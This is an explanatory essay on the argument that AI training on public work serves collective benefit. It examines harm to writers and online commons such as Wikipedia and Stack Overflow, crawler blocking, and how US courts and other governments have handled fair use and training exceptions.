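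Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some evidence on how novelists have fared. They looked for rare expressions, which they defined as those appearing in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. According to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*, such expressions covered 45% of the text in those of the 50 best-selling books that had substantial AI text. One example was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Among top sellers with substantial AI text, books that overlapped more with existing ones also earned more, while books without AI text showed no such pattern.

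That suggests that training on novels helps AI novels sell, which would connect authors' losses to the use of their books. But the link is only a correlation, and two writers can arrive at the same simile independently. The test also excludes language that circulates online, so it provides little evidence about blogs and forum posts and applies mainly to books that developers obtained as printed or pirated copies.

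A developer could test more directly how training on a creator's work affects that creator. It could leave the work of a random group of illustrators out of the training data, then compare their commissions with those of similar illustrators whose work it included. This would detect harm from imitation of a particular style, but not harm from using everyone's pictures together, because both groups would be competing with the same generator.

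### Contributors, countries and languages

Most chatbot users who have posted something online have probably gained overall. The median American user values access at about $138 a year, far more than most people's posts would earn at $1.80 an essay.

A freelance writer earning $2,000 a month who loses 5% of that income is down $100 a month, almost nine times what a chatbot is worth to the median user. The mean user values it at $124.50, so a writer who relies heavily on AI could still come out ahead, but one who loses half her income could not. An average over all contributors would obscure her loss because it would also include millions of small gains.

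Contributors in poorer countries are less likely to receive even the free chatbot. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The gap had widened from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter to 12.6, though the North's rate was still about 1.8 times the South's. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing equipment needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds that weak skills and institutions limit what countries can do with AI once they have access, and recommends cheap, specialised tools adapted to local languages.

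The trend in languages is more encouraging. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, and that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. But fast relative growth is easier from a low starting point, and OpenAI does not give the number of users in each region. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

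Better models do seem to increase use. Microsoft partly credits improvements in Asian languages for the recent growth in AI use in Asia, and in South Korea use rose from 37.1% to 40.6% of working-age people in one quarter. This supports OpenAI's claim that models serve more people when their training data covers more languages. It also means that work in a language with little text online is worth more to a developer than another English essay. If its writers refused to let it be used, other speakers of that language would lose more than English speakers would from a similar refusal.

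Losses can cross borders more easily than gains. A freelancer in Kenya who writes for American clients can lose work as soon as those clients start using chatbots, even if few people around her use them.

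## Whether unreturned use wears out the commons

Some critics of free training accept the aim of the collective-benefit argument. They argue that if public work matters because everyone gains from it, a practice that leaves everyone with less of it fails by the argument's own standard. This objection does not require believing that creators own their posts or deserve a share of the profits. These critics worry that in ten years there may no longer be a good encyclopedia, a busy programming forum or free bread recipes.

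### What copying uses up

Copying the baker's recipe leaves the recipe intact, but other things that keep her blog going can run out. Her server can answer only so many requests a second, so a crawler that sends too many slows the page for everyone else. Chatbots can draw her readers away. Her free evenings are also limited, and she may stop using them to write posts if nobody reads or credits her.

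In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities prevent this kind of exhaustion in shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which local people had managed for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 stopped villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Owners with more cows on the pasture usually owed more labour or money for its upkeep. Ostrom found that most of the commons that lasted had rules like these, which matched what users took to what they put in.

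Most developers take text from the web in bulk and have no obligation to help maintain it, so Ostrom's finding is a reason to worry. But training a model on a recipe doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass, so the comparison holds only for servers, attention and effort. Use is also harder to trace online than on a pasture, where Ostrom's villagers could see whose cows were grazing. In 2025, Wikipedia's hosts discovered that a surge of apparently human visitors had been bots built to escape detection, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*.

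### The cost of serving crawlers

When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, and quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Some of the site's internet connections filled up for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, normally has room for such surges. But the bandwidth used to download pictures and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because bots were collecting images for AI models.

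A bot's visit also tends to cost more than a person's. Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but has to fetch rarely read pages from a central one, which is more expensive. People mostly read the popular pages, while crawlers work through everything. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. For each page view, bots therefore caused about

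(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) = 3.4

times as much expensive traffic as people did.

Those percentages cover bots of every kind. According to a more recent Wikimedia figure cited by Copyhype, bots associated with AI training cause nearly a third of Wikimedia's most bandwidth-intensive traffic. Smaller hosts have similar trouble. In a 2025 survey of 66 open-access repositories, which offer research papers for free, more than 90% reported that AI bots were scraping their sites, and roughly two-thirds of those had suffered service disruptions.

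A Wikipedia editor known as HaeB thought Wikimedia was partly to blame. Anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts little strain on the servers, but Wikimedia had offered no such download of its image collection for over a decade. Mueller replied that bots were also scraping material that was available in bulk. She thought companies probably preferred tools that work on any website to ones made for Wikimedia.

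Both explanations may be right, and under either one the cost comes from how developers collect the work. A developer that used the bulk downloads could train on all of Wikipedia's text at very little cost to Wikimedia. The strain on servers is therefore a good reason to control crawlers or charge for heavy use, but not a reason to forbid training.

### Readers who stop visiting

Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. Pew Research Center notes that the foundation blamed generative AI and AI search summaries. The foundation also mentioned social platforms. Comparing one year with the next cannot separate these causes.

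*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured how Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results, affected visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, but most of Europe did not get them by default until 2025. The study compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French. By the end of 2024, the summaries had reduced search visits to the English articles by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from there, American search visits fell by 12% to 14%. Google disputes the study's measure of visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals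 About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

A rule that developers must ask permission first would not have prevented this loss, because Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its text with credit. If people found the right answer elsewhere, fewer visits are not in themselves a loss to the public, but they could do harm later. Wikimedia warned that they could lead to fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. That is plausible, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it, but the evidence is limited so far. Research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that views of some Wikipedia articles clearly fell after ChatGPT's release, but found weaker evidence that editing fell.

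### Contributors who stop posting

The sharpest decline is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. It received about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, a fall of 92%, according to figures in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and were down to 1,442 in July 2026.

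Defenders of AI can fairly reply that the decline began earlier. The number of questions asked each year fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and users had long complained about hostile moderators. To separate ChatGPT's effect from that trend, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

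Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this method would also pick up anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the researchers could rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found false effects as large as those in published studies.

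A decline with other causes can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. On a smaller site, a forum for developers who use the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already dropped by 64% during an earlier slump in cryptocurrency prices. The site's most highly rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022, so most of the experts had left before ChatGPT could have driven them away.

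AI is still the most likely main cause of Stack Overflow's recent collapse, because the earlier decline was far too slow to explain a 92% fall. The Reddit result suggests other communities may be safer, perhaps because people go there for company and experience as well as facts. However, the main Reddit comparison ended in May 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and far fewer people used them.

The loss would matter less if only easy questions had disappeared. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of Python questions on Stack Overflow. The share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to 53.8% three years after ChatGPT's release, while basic ones almost vanished. But the total shrank so much that the number of advanced questions must have fallen too. If the same percentages applied to the whole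 site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

A programmer who asks a chatbot usually benefits from a faster answer, but people who would later have found that answer on Stack Overflow lose out. A public answer can help thousands of strangers, while a chatbot's answer reaches one person and leaves a record that only the chatbot's developer can use. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, such records give the leading developers an advantage over competitors who rely on public data. This is closer to enclosure than training is, because new knowledge goes into a private collection instead of a public one.

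AI might also help people contribute. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* suggests that AI could help community members answer a wider range of questions, and authors have released more books since language models spread. But people who get more done do not always share more. *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, individual programmers' output has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews, comments and discussions.

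People may stop contributing because they no longer need the site or because they resent how companies use their work. The Stack Overflow studies mostly capture the first reason, which would apply even if AI developers had paid for every post. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) offers some evidence of resentment, describing protests over the use of members' posts after Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024. The protests do not show how many people left out of resentment, and the number may be small.

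### Sites that restrict access

Website owners have responded by blocking crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. Almost 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the main AI-related crawlers.

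| Text from | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |

Terms of service were stricter, and 45% of the text in one dataset came from sites whose terms restricted crawling. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict a further 2 to 4% of all the text by April 2025.

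Later studies show that blocking has spread, though more slowly. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found that sites added rules for AI crawlers rapidly at first and then more slowly, and that a small but growing number of sites explicitly allow the crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand barred OpenAI's training crawler in mid-2025. These figures count sites, not text, so they do not show how much more text has become restricted since 2024.

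The restrictions have not clearly made training data worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored the educational quality of samples from a widely used dataset, and the share of text that scored well rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This fits the earlier finding that leaving out sites that had opted out barely affected small models. News is more of a concern, because 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with under 4% of those rated low. A developer that respected these refusals without adjusting for them would collect relatively more unreliable news.

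People can still read a page that blocks crawlers. The public would lose much more if sites moved behind logins or paywalls, or closed. Longpre and colleagues expect small sites to do this unless they get a better way to control how developers use their work, but did not measure how many already had.

Blocking already harms some other users of the web. About a third of the sites in the study that barred at least one of the other crawlers also barred the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages. Many also barred Common Crawl, whose archive is reportedly cited in more than 10,000 research articles. Some owners block these non-profit organisations because AI developers train on their archives, and others ban every crawler because listing each AI company is tedious. Future historians may therefore find unintended gaps in the record.

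### Reuse and neglect

The technology writer Molly White publishes some of her own work under an open licence. In *Wait, not like that*, she argues that the danger comes from AI companies undermining the projects they rely on, not from their reuse of open work. She sees no reason to mind if a child learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat without visiting the Wikipedia page behind the answer, because the volunteers who wrote it wanted people to learn. She worries that AI companies could draw so much money, labour and attention away from Wikipedia that it fails, leaving those companies in control of access to what its volunteers wrote.

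White therefore also criticises many of the ways creators protect themselves. Paywalls keep out people who cannot afford them, and tests that check whether visitors are human can keep out disabled people. Stricter licences may not help, since developers already train on work that has no open licence.

White suspects that developers endanger sites they need for future training because they think only months ahead. But even a far-sighted company might not pay to support those sites. Suppose a forum costs $5 million a year to run and is worth $2 million a year to each of ten developers. Together they gain $20 million, so the forum is worth keeping open. Yet no single developer would spend $5 million to gain $2 million, and each would prefer the others to pay. The villagers of Törbel solved this problem with a rule that bound everyone who used the pasture.

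In a related legal argument, Copyhype's July 2026 article says that a court weighing the public benefits of training should also count the work people will produce in future and the burden scraping places on those who produce and host it. Money that Wikimedia spends on handling bots can't go toward supporting volunteers or improving its articles. Copyhype argues that free training works against the purpose of copyright if it leaves fewer public resources in the long run.

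The principle is sound, because a benefit to everyone should include people who will go online in ten years. But Copyhype's main examples concern the cost of crawling, which a developer can avoid by using bulk downloads, and the loss of visitors, which can happen even when training is licensed. White shares Copyhype's worry about upkeep but thinks it is probably best if US courts allow training.

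A defender could also answer that future models will depend less on public forums. For example, a model can learn from running a program and checking the result, without any human post. If that works well, Stack Overflow's decline may do little harm to AI. The decline would still harm people who can't or won't use a company's chatbot, since they would be left with an ageing archive.

### Paying for upkeep

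The most direct remedy is to charge heavy users for access while keeping the work free. Wikimedia does this through Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that delivers its content to companies in bulk. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers. This is close to the rule in Törbel, because the heaviest users contribute the most and ordinary readers pay nothing.

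The limits on scrapers have costs of their own. In April 2025, Wikimedia asked anyone downloading its media files to stay below 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files average 3 megabytes each, a complete copy would take

144,000,000 × 3 × 8 ÷ 25 = 138 million seconds,

or more than four years. HaeB pointed out that volunteers need to be able to copy the whole collection, because the possibility of moving it elsewhere keeps Wikimedia accountable to them. A free or cheap bulk download for non-commercial users would protect both the servers and that freedom.

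Creative Commons is working on another approach, called CC signals. The organisation or community that looks after a large collection would state what it expects from developers who use the collection. According to Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025), the aim is to uphold "reciprocity, recognition, and sustainability". A museum might let developers train on its photographs but ask for credit and a contribution to hosting costs, requests that a robots.txt file can't express.

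White supports the idea but doubts that developers will comply if they are only asked to. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has introduced a simpler signal that lets sites state separate preferences for search and AI training. Google says its crawlers do not follow it, according to PPC Land's *Google's crawler math turns against it as the open web pushes back*. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons says its own approach has moved "from expressing preferences to rebalancing power", but that it does not yet have all the answers. A levy that gave part of its proceeds to libraries and open knowledge projects would not depend on developers' goodwill.

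Money can pay for servers and staff, but it cannot replace readers or volunteers. Prominent links might do more to bring people back. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study that found comments in Reddit communities rose by 12% after Google introduced its AI summaries, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest this may be because the summaries link to Reddit so often. But neither money nor links will bring back programmers who no longer have questions to ask. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by another 73% in the year after it made its deal with OpenAI.

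## How courts and governments have weighed public benefit

US judges can weigh the public's gain from unlicensed copying when they decide whether the copying is fair use. Elsewhere, legislators have mostly weighed that gain in advance, either writing an exception that covers AI training or declining to write one. Few of these officials doubt that AI is valuable, but they disagree about how much of its value depends on copying without permission or payment.

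### Where benefit enters fair use

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code, which it had copied so that programmers who already knew Java could easily write apps for Android phones. The Court told judges weighing the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market, to take into account "the public benefits the copying will likely produce". They should ask whether those benefits are related to copyright's concern with new expression, and how important they are compared with the money the copyright owner is likely to lose.

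Both questions narrow the collective-benefit argument. The benefit has to come from the copying, so a developer can't simply list everything AI does. A benefit unrelated to new expression, such as military strength, fits the Court's test less well than new books or new software. The Court added that these questions will not be relevant in every fair use case.

Since *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, judges assessing harm have had to consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. This resembles Parfit's advice to consider the combined effects of a set of acts. The rule makes it hard for a developer to argue that using one book among millions made no difference.

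Courts can rule against a use that benefits the public. The Internet Archive scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies for free, and in 2024 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was not fair use. The judges accepted that readers gained in the short term, but thought the public would lose in the long run if authors had less reason to write. The same court would hear any appeal in the OpenAI litigation. OpenAI can answer that the Archive gave readers whole books, which ChatGPT very rarely does.

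### Ross and the Westlaw headnotes

A federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a dispute between Westlaw's owner and Ross Intelligence. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross wanted a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The finished tool generated no text of its own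 and never showed users a headnote, but Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports Ross's argument that using the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice. In March 2026, Ross added that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

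In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, called it a hotly debated question whether letting AI train on copyrighted material benefits the public, and left it to a jury. In February 2025 he reversed himself and decided most of the case, a change that *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Feirman et al., 2025) describes as unexpected. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) reasoned that the public could already read the judicial opinions and had no right to Westlaw's summaries of them. He also reasoned that Ross could have written its own training questions, or paid someone to write them without copying.

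The appeals court agreed with the result. Ross argued that training was a new use because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross only fed them to a computer. The judges focused on the purpose of the training. Because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross also had about ten million free opinions to work from, but used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

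Ross pointed out that it had used only about 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08%. The ruling covers 2,243 of those 22,000. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work in itself. The same reasoning would apply to a blog post in a training corpus, however small its share.

Five months earlier, the same court had been much more receptive to a claim of public benefit. The website UpCodes had republished copyrighted technical standards that governments had adopted into their building codes. The court found that this was probably fair use, and Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the court valued the site for telling people "only what the law is". UpCodes had to copy the standards because they were the law, whereas Ross could have offered the public its search engine without copying any headnotes. The owner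 of the standards had also failed to prove that UpCodes took its customers.

The Ross ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and it concerns a tool that was not generative and competed directly with its source. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports a much broader rule, that training is never fair use where a market for licences exists or is emerging. The opinion's summary of its holding relies on the similar purpose and the direct competition, and does not include that rule.

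Other courts could still apply the ruling's method. If judges ask what the training was for, an image generator that sells illustrations looks rather like Ross, while a chatbot that translates letters seems to serve a very different purpose from the novels it learned from. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' side. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad fair use, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the decision does fair use a disservice.

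### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases about generative models in the same week of June 2025. Both sided with the developers on training, but for conflicting reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied by scanning printed books it had bought and by downloading more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and described the technology as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The authors did not claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users, but they complained that training it would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He also approved the scanning of books that Anthropic had paid for.

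But Alsup ruled separately on the pirated copies. Anthropic had kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on, and he found that the later training did not excuse this. A developer could therefore have a lawful and valuable purpose and still be liable for how it got the books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Meta argued that stopping such training would badly harm the public interest. Judge Vince Chhabria called the idea that rulings against developers would halt the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from their models, so they would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them. Critics make the same objection to premise 4 of the collective-benefit argument, which says that asking or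 paying would prevent the benefits.

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. Tests showed that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of their books. The authors also claimed the fees Meta would have paid for a licence, but both judges refused to count fees for training as market harm. The reasoning is circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. (In *Ross*, Bibas did count a potential market for training data.)

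Chhabria's ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued, and he said it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He thought developers would lose many such cases if authors brought better evidence. He also rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the effort it would otherwise take.

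### The Bartz settlement

After the ruling in *Bartz*, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies alone. In July 2025, Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other rightsholders whose books were in two of the pirate libraries, which greatly raised the stakes. Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work, so with the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement, the range for the roughly 482,000 books on the final list was

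482,000 × $750 = $362 million to 482,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files. Mills reports that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, so the amount reflects the damages Anthropic risked for piracy rather than the books' value for training Claude. This makes the settlement a poor benchmark for training on unlicensed material, although Mills calls it one.

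To qualify for the settlement, a book had to be registered on time with the US Copyright Office. Most people who post online never register anything, so a similar settlement over blogs would leave out nearly all of them.

### Market dilution as a legal claim

The better evidence Chhabria had in mind was of market dilution. Suppose a romance writer sells 10,000 copies of each new novel. Chatbots then help other people publish a thousand romances that copy none of her sentences or characters, and her sales fall to 8,000. Her 2,000 lost sales are harm under the fourth factor if dilution counts, but not on the traditional view, because none of the new books is a substitute copy of hers. Chhabria thought unknown novelists had more to fear from dilution than famous ones.

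The US Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a few weeks earlier, in a pre-publication report released in May 2025. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but thought that the speed and scale of AI output posed a serious risk to markets for the kinds of work used in training. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that commercial use of huge collections to make competing work went beyond established limits, especially where developers had obtained the collections illegally. The Trump administration moved to dismiss the head of the Office the day after the report came out.

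The Justice Department now takes the opposite view from the Copyright Office. In its September 2026 statement to the New York court, it called dilution "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Sag (2026) agrees in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, stressing that Chhabria's remarks were not needed to decide the case and came without full argument from the parties. Other judges therefore do not have to follow them.

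Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition". *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) explains that the group thinks the fourth factor concerns substitutes for an author's protected expression, not new books that appeal to the same readers. EFF gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels but cannot stop anyone from publishing a rival romance that copies nothing of hers. Authors Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A court that accepted dilution for chatbots might later apply it to a scholar who copied a thousand novels to analyse their plots and then wrote a popular guide to writing novels.

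This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban the competing books, but a weaker one to the authors in these cases, who are challenging the copies that developers made for training. A developer that has copied books needs a defence, unlike a rival novelist who has copied nothing, however many readers she takes. In assessing that defence, judges must consider how the use affects the market, and the wording of the law does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies.

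Causation is harder for the authors to prove. They need to show that training on copyrighted novels caused the flood of new romances, and that fewer would have appeared if developers had used only books they had permission to use. The study of self-published novels on Amazon shows falling revenue per book, which is far more evidence than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs offered, but it cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of AI in general.

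If judges do count dilution, they will also have to decide whether the new books are a public benefit. *Google v. Oracle* treats new expression as the kind of benefit that copyright exists to encourage, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that the extra choice left readers slightly better off. The same thousand romances would then count as both a harm to the novelist and a benefit to the public, and a judge would have very little guidance on how to compare the two.

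### The cases still open

The largest test is *In re OpenAI*, which combines suits by news publishers, authors and others before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. The court has not yet approved the proposed class of book authors, so a ruling might at first cover only the named plaintiffs.

Kang counts 56 briefs from outside groups, probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution, and only the market for licences drew more comment. Unions in the creative industries quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that as the company's models improved, genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales to them. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies,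 argues that copying without a licence is itself a competition problem. EFF and the Justice Department argue the reverse, that compulsory licensing would protect the largest firms.

Stein has already ruled on one question about consent. He dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken the law against bypassing technical locks by ignoring robots.txt. He reasoned that robots.txt files are "merely requests" and do not control access. An owner who wants a legally protected barrier may therefore need a login or a paywall, which would also keep out readers.

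The Justice Department's statement gives the fullest official version of the collective-benefit argument. The department says that language models are already helping researchers make major breakthroughs, and that a narrow reading of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (quoted in MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Court*, 2026). It also says that paid licensing would put US companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026). The first claim fits the test in *Google v. Oracle* fairly well, but the second fits poorly because an advantage for American companies benefits one country and has little to do with new expression. It is also an odd reason for anyone who believes that AI should benefit all of mankind. The United States is not a party to the case, and Stein may give the statement whatever weight he chooses.

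In California, *Concord v. Anthropic* raises the same questions about song lyrics. The music publishers sued in October 2023 over about 500 songs. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to halt the training while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. Both sides then asked Lee to rule without a trial, and Anthropic's claim that it needed essentially all public text comes from its filing on that request. In January 2026, publishers filed a second suit accusing Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs. After *Bartz*, claims about how a developer obtained its copies are the safer ones for rightsholders to bring.

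### What governments have chosen

Outside the United States, legislators mostly decide how to weigh public benefit against consent and payment. The table shows the legal position of a company that trains a model for profit.

| Place | Does the company need permission? | Official position on payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not if the use is fair, which courts decide case by case | The Justice Department opposes broad compulsory licensing |
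| European Union | Only if the rightsholder has opted out | Parliament wants fair payment, but the law requires none |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for copying done in Britain | The government has no settled plan |
| Australia | Yes | A Senate committee wants a payment mechanism |
| Japan | Usually not | The law requires none |

Japan's copyright law comes closest to the collective-benefit argument. A change that took effect in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, lets anyone copy works for data analysis, provided they are not copying them to enjoy the expression and do not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The second condition leaves some room for the arguments about harm that American judges consider.

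The EU's opt-out rule also predates ChatGPT. Legislators adopted it in 2019 with data analysis in mind, and many creators doubt that it was meant to cover chatbots. The AI Act of 2024 still relies on it, requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to the Act's Recital 106, this requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, says legislators drafted the recital to stop exactly what the US Justice Department is defending. A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, so European courts may not enforce it as written.

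A right to opt out does little if crawlers cannot recognise the refusal. From December 2025 to January 2026, the European Commission consulted on which machine-readable opt-out signals developers should have to follow, aiming to publish an agreed list. A good list would help people who post work on their own websites. It would help less when others have reposted the work, and it would not provide payment. In March 2026, the European Parliament also called for fair payment, in a resolution that does not bind the Commission.

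European judges have begun to define the limits of the exception. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which its models had memorised and could repeat. The court held that the exception covers analysing a work but not storing it inside a model. Public benefit played little part in the ruling because the legislature had already decided which uses to allow.

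The British government has twice backed away from letting AI developers use copyrighted work without a licence. In 2022, it proposed to let anyone mine such work for any purpose, with no opt-out, but it dropped the plan the next year after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024, a new government opened a consultation on its preferred version, which included an opt-out. It received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and only 3% backed the government's plan. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation, so those figures don't measure public opinion. The House of Lords also voted repeatedly to make developers disclose what they had used. In March 2026, the government said that it no longer had a preferred option.

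Australia considered a similar exception and rejected it. In an August 2025 report, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and asked whether developers should be free to mine copyrighted work. The government ruled out the exception two months later. A Senate committee on AI had already recommended in November 2024 that developers disclose, license and pay for the copyrighted works they use. The committee also asked the government to find a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work.

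The A$116 billion estimate has the same weakness as the American survey of what chatbots are worth to users. It measures the gain from having AI, but the proposed exception would only have affected how some AI was trained. Australians can use ChatGPT regardless of their country's copyright rules on training, because OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

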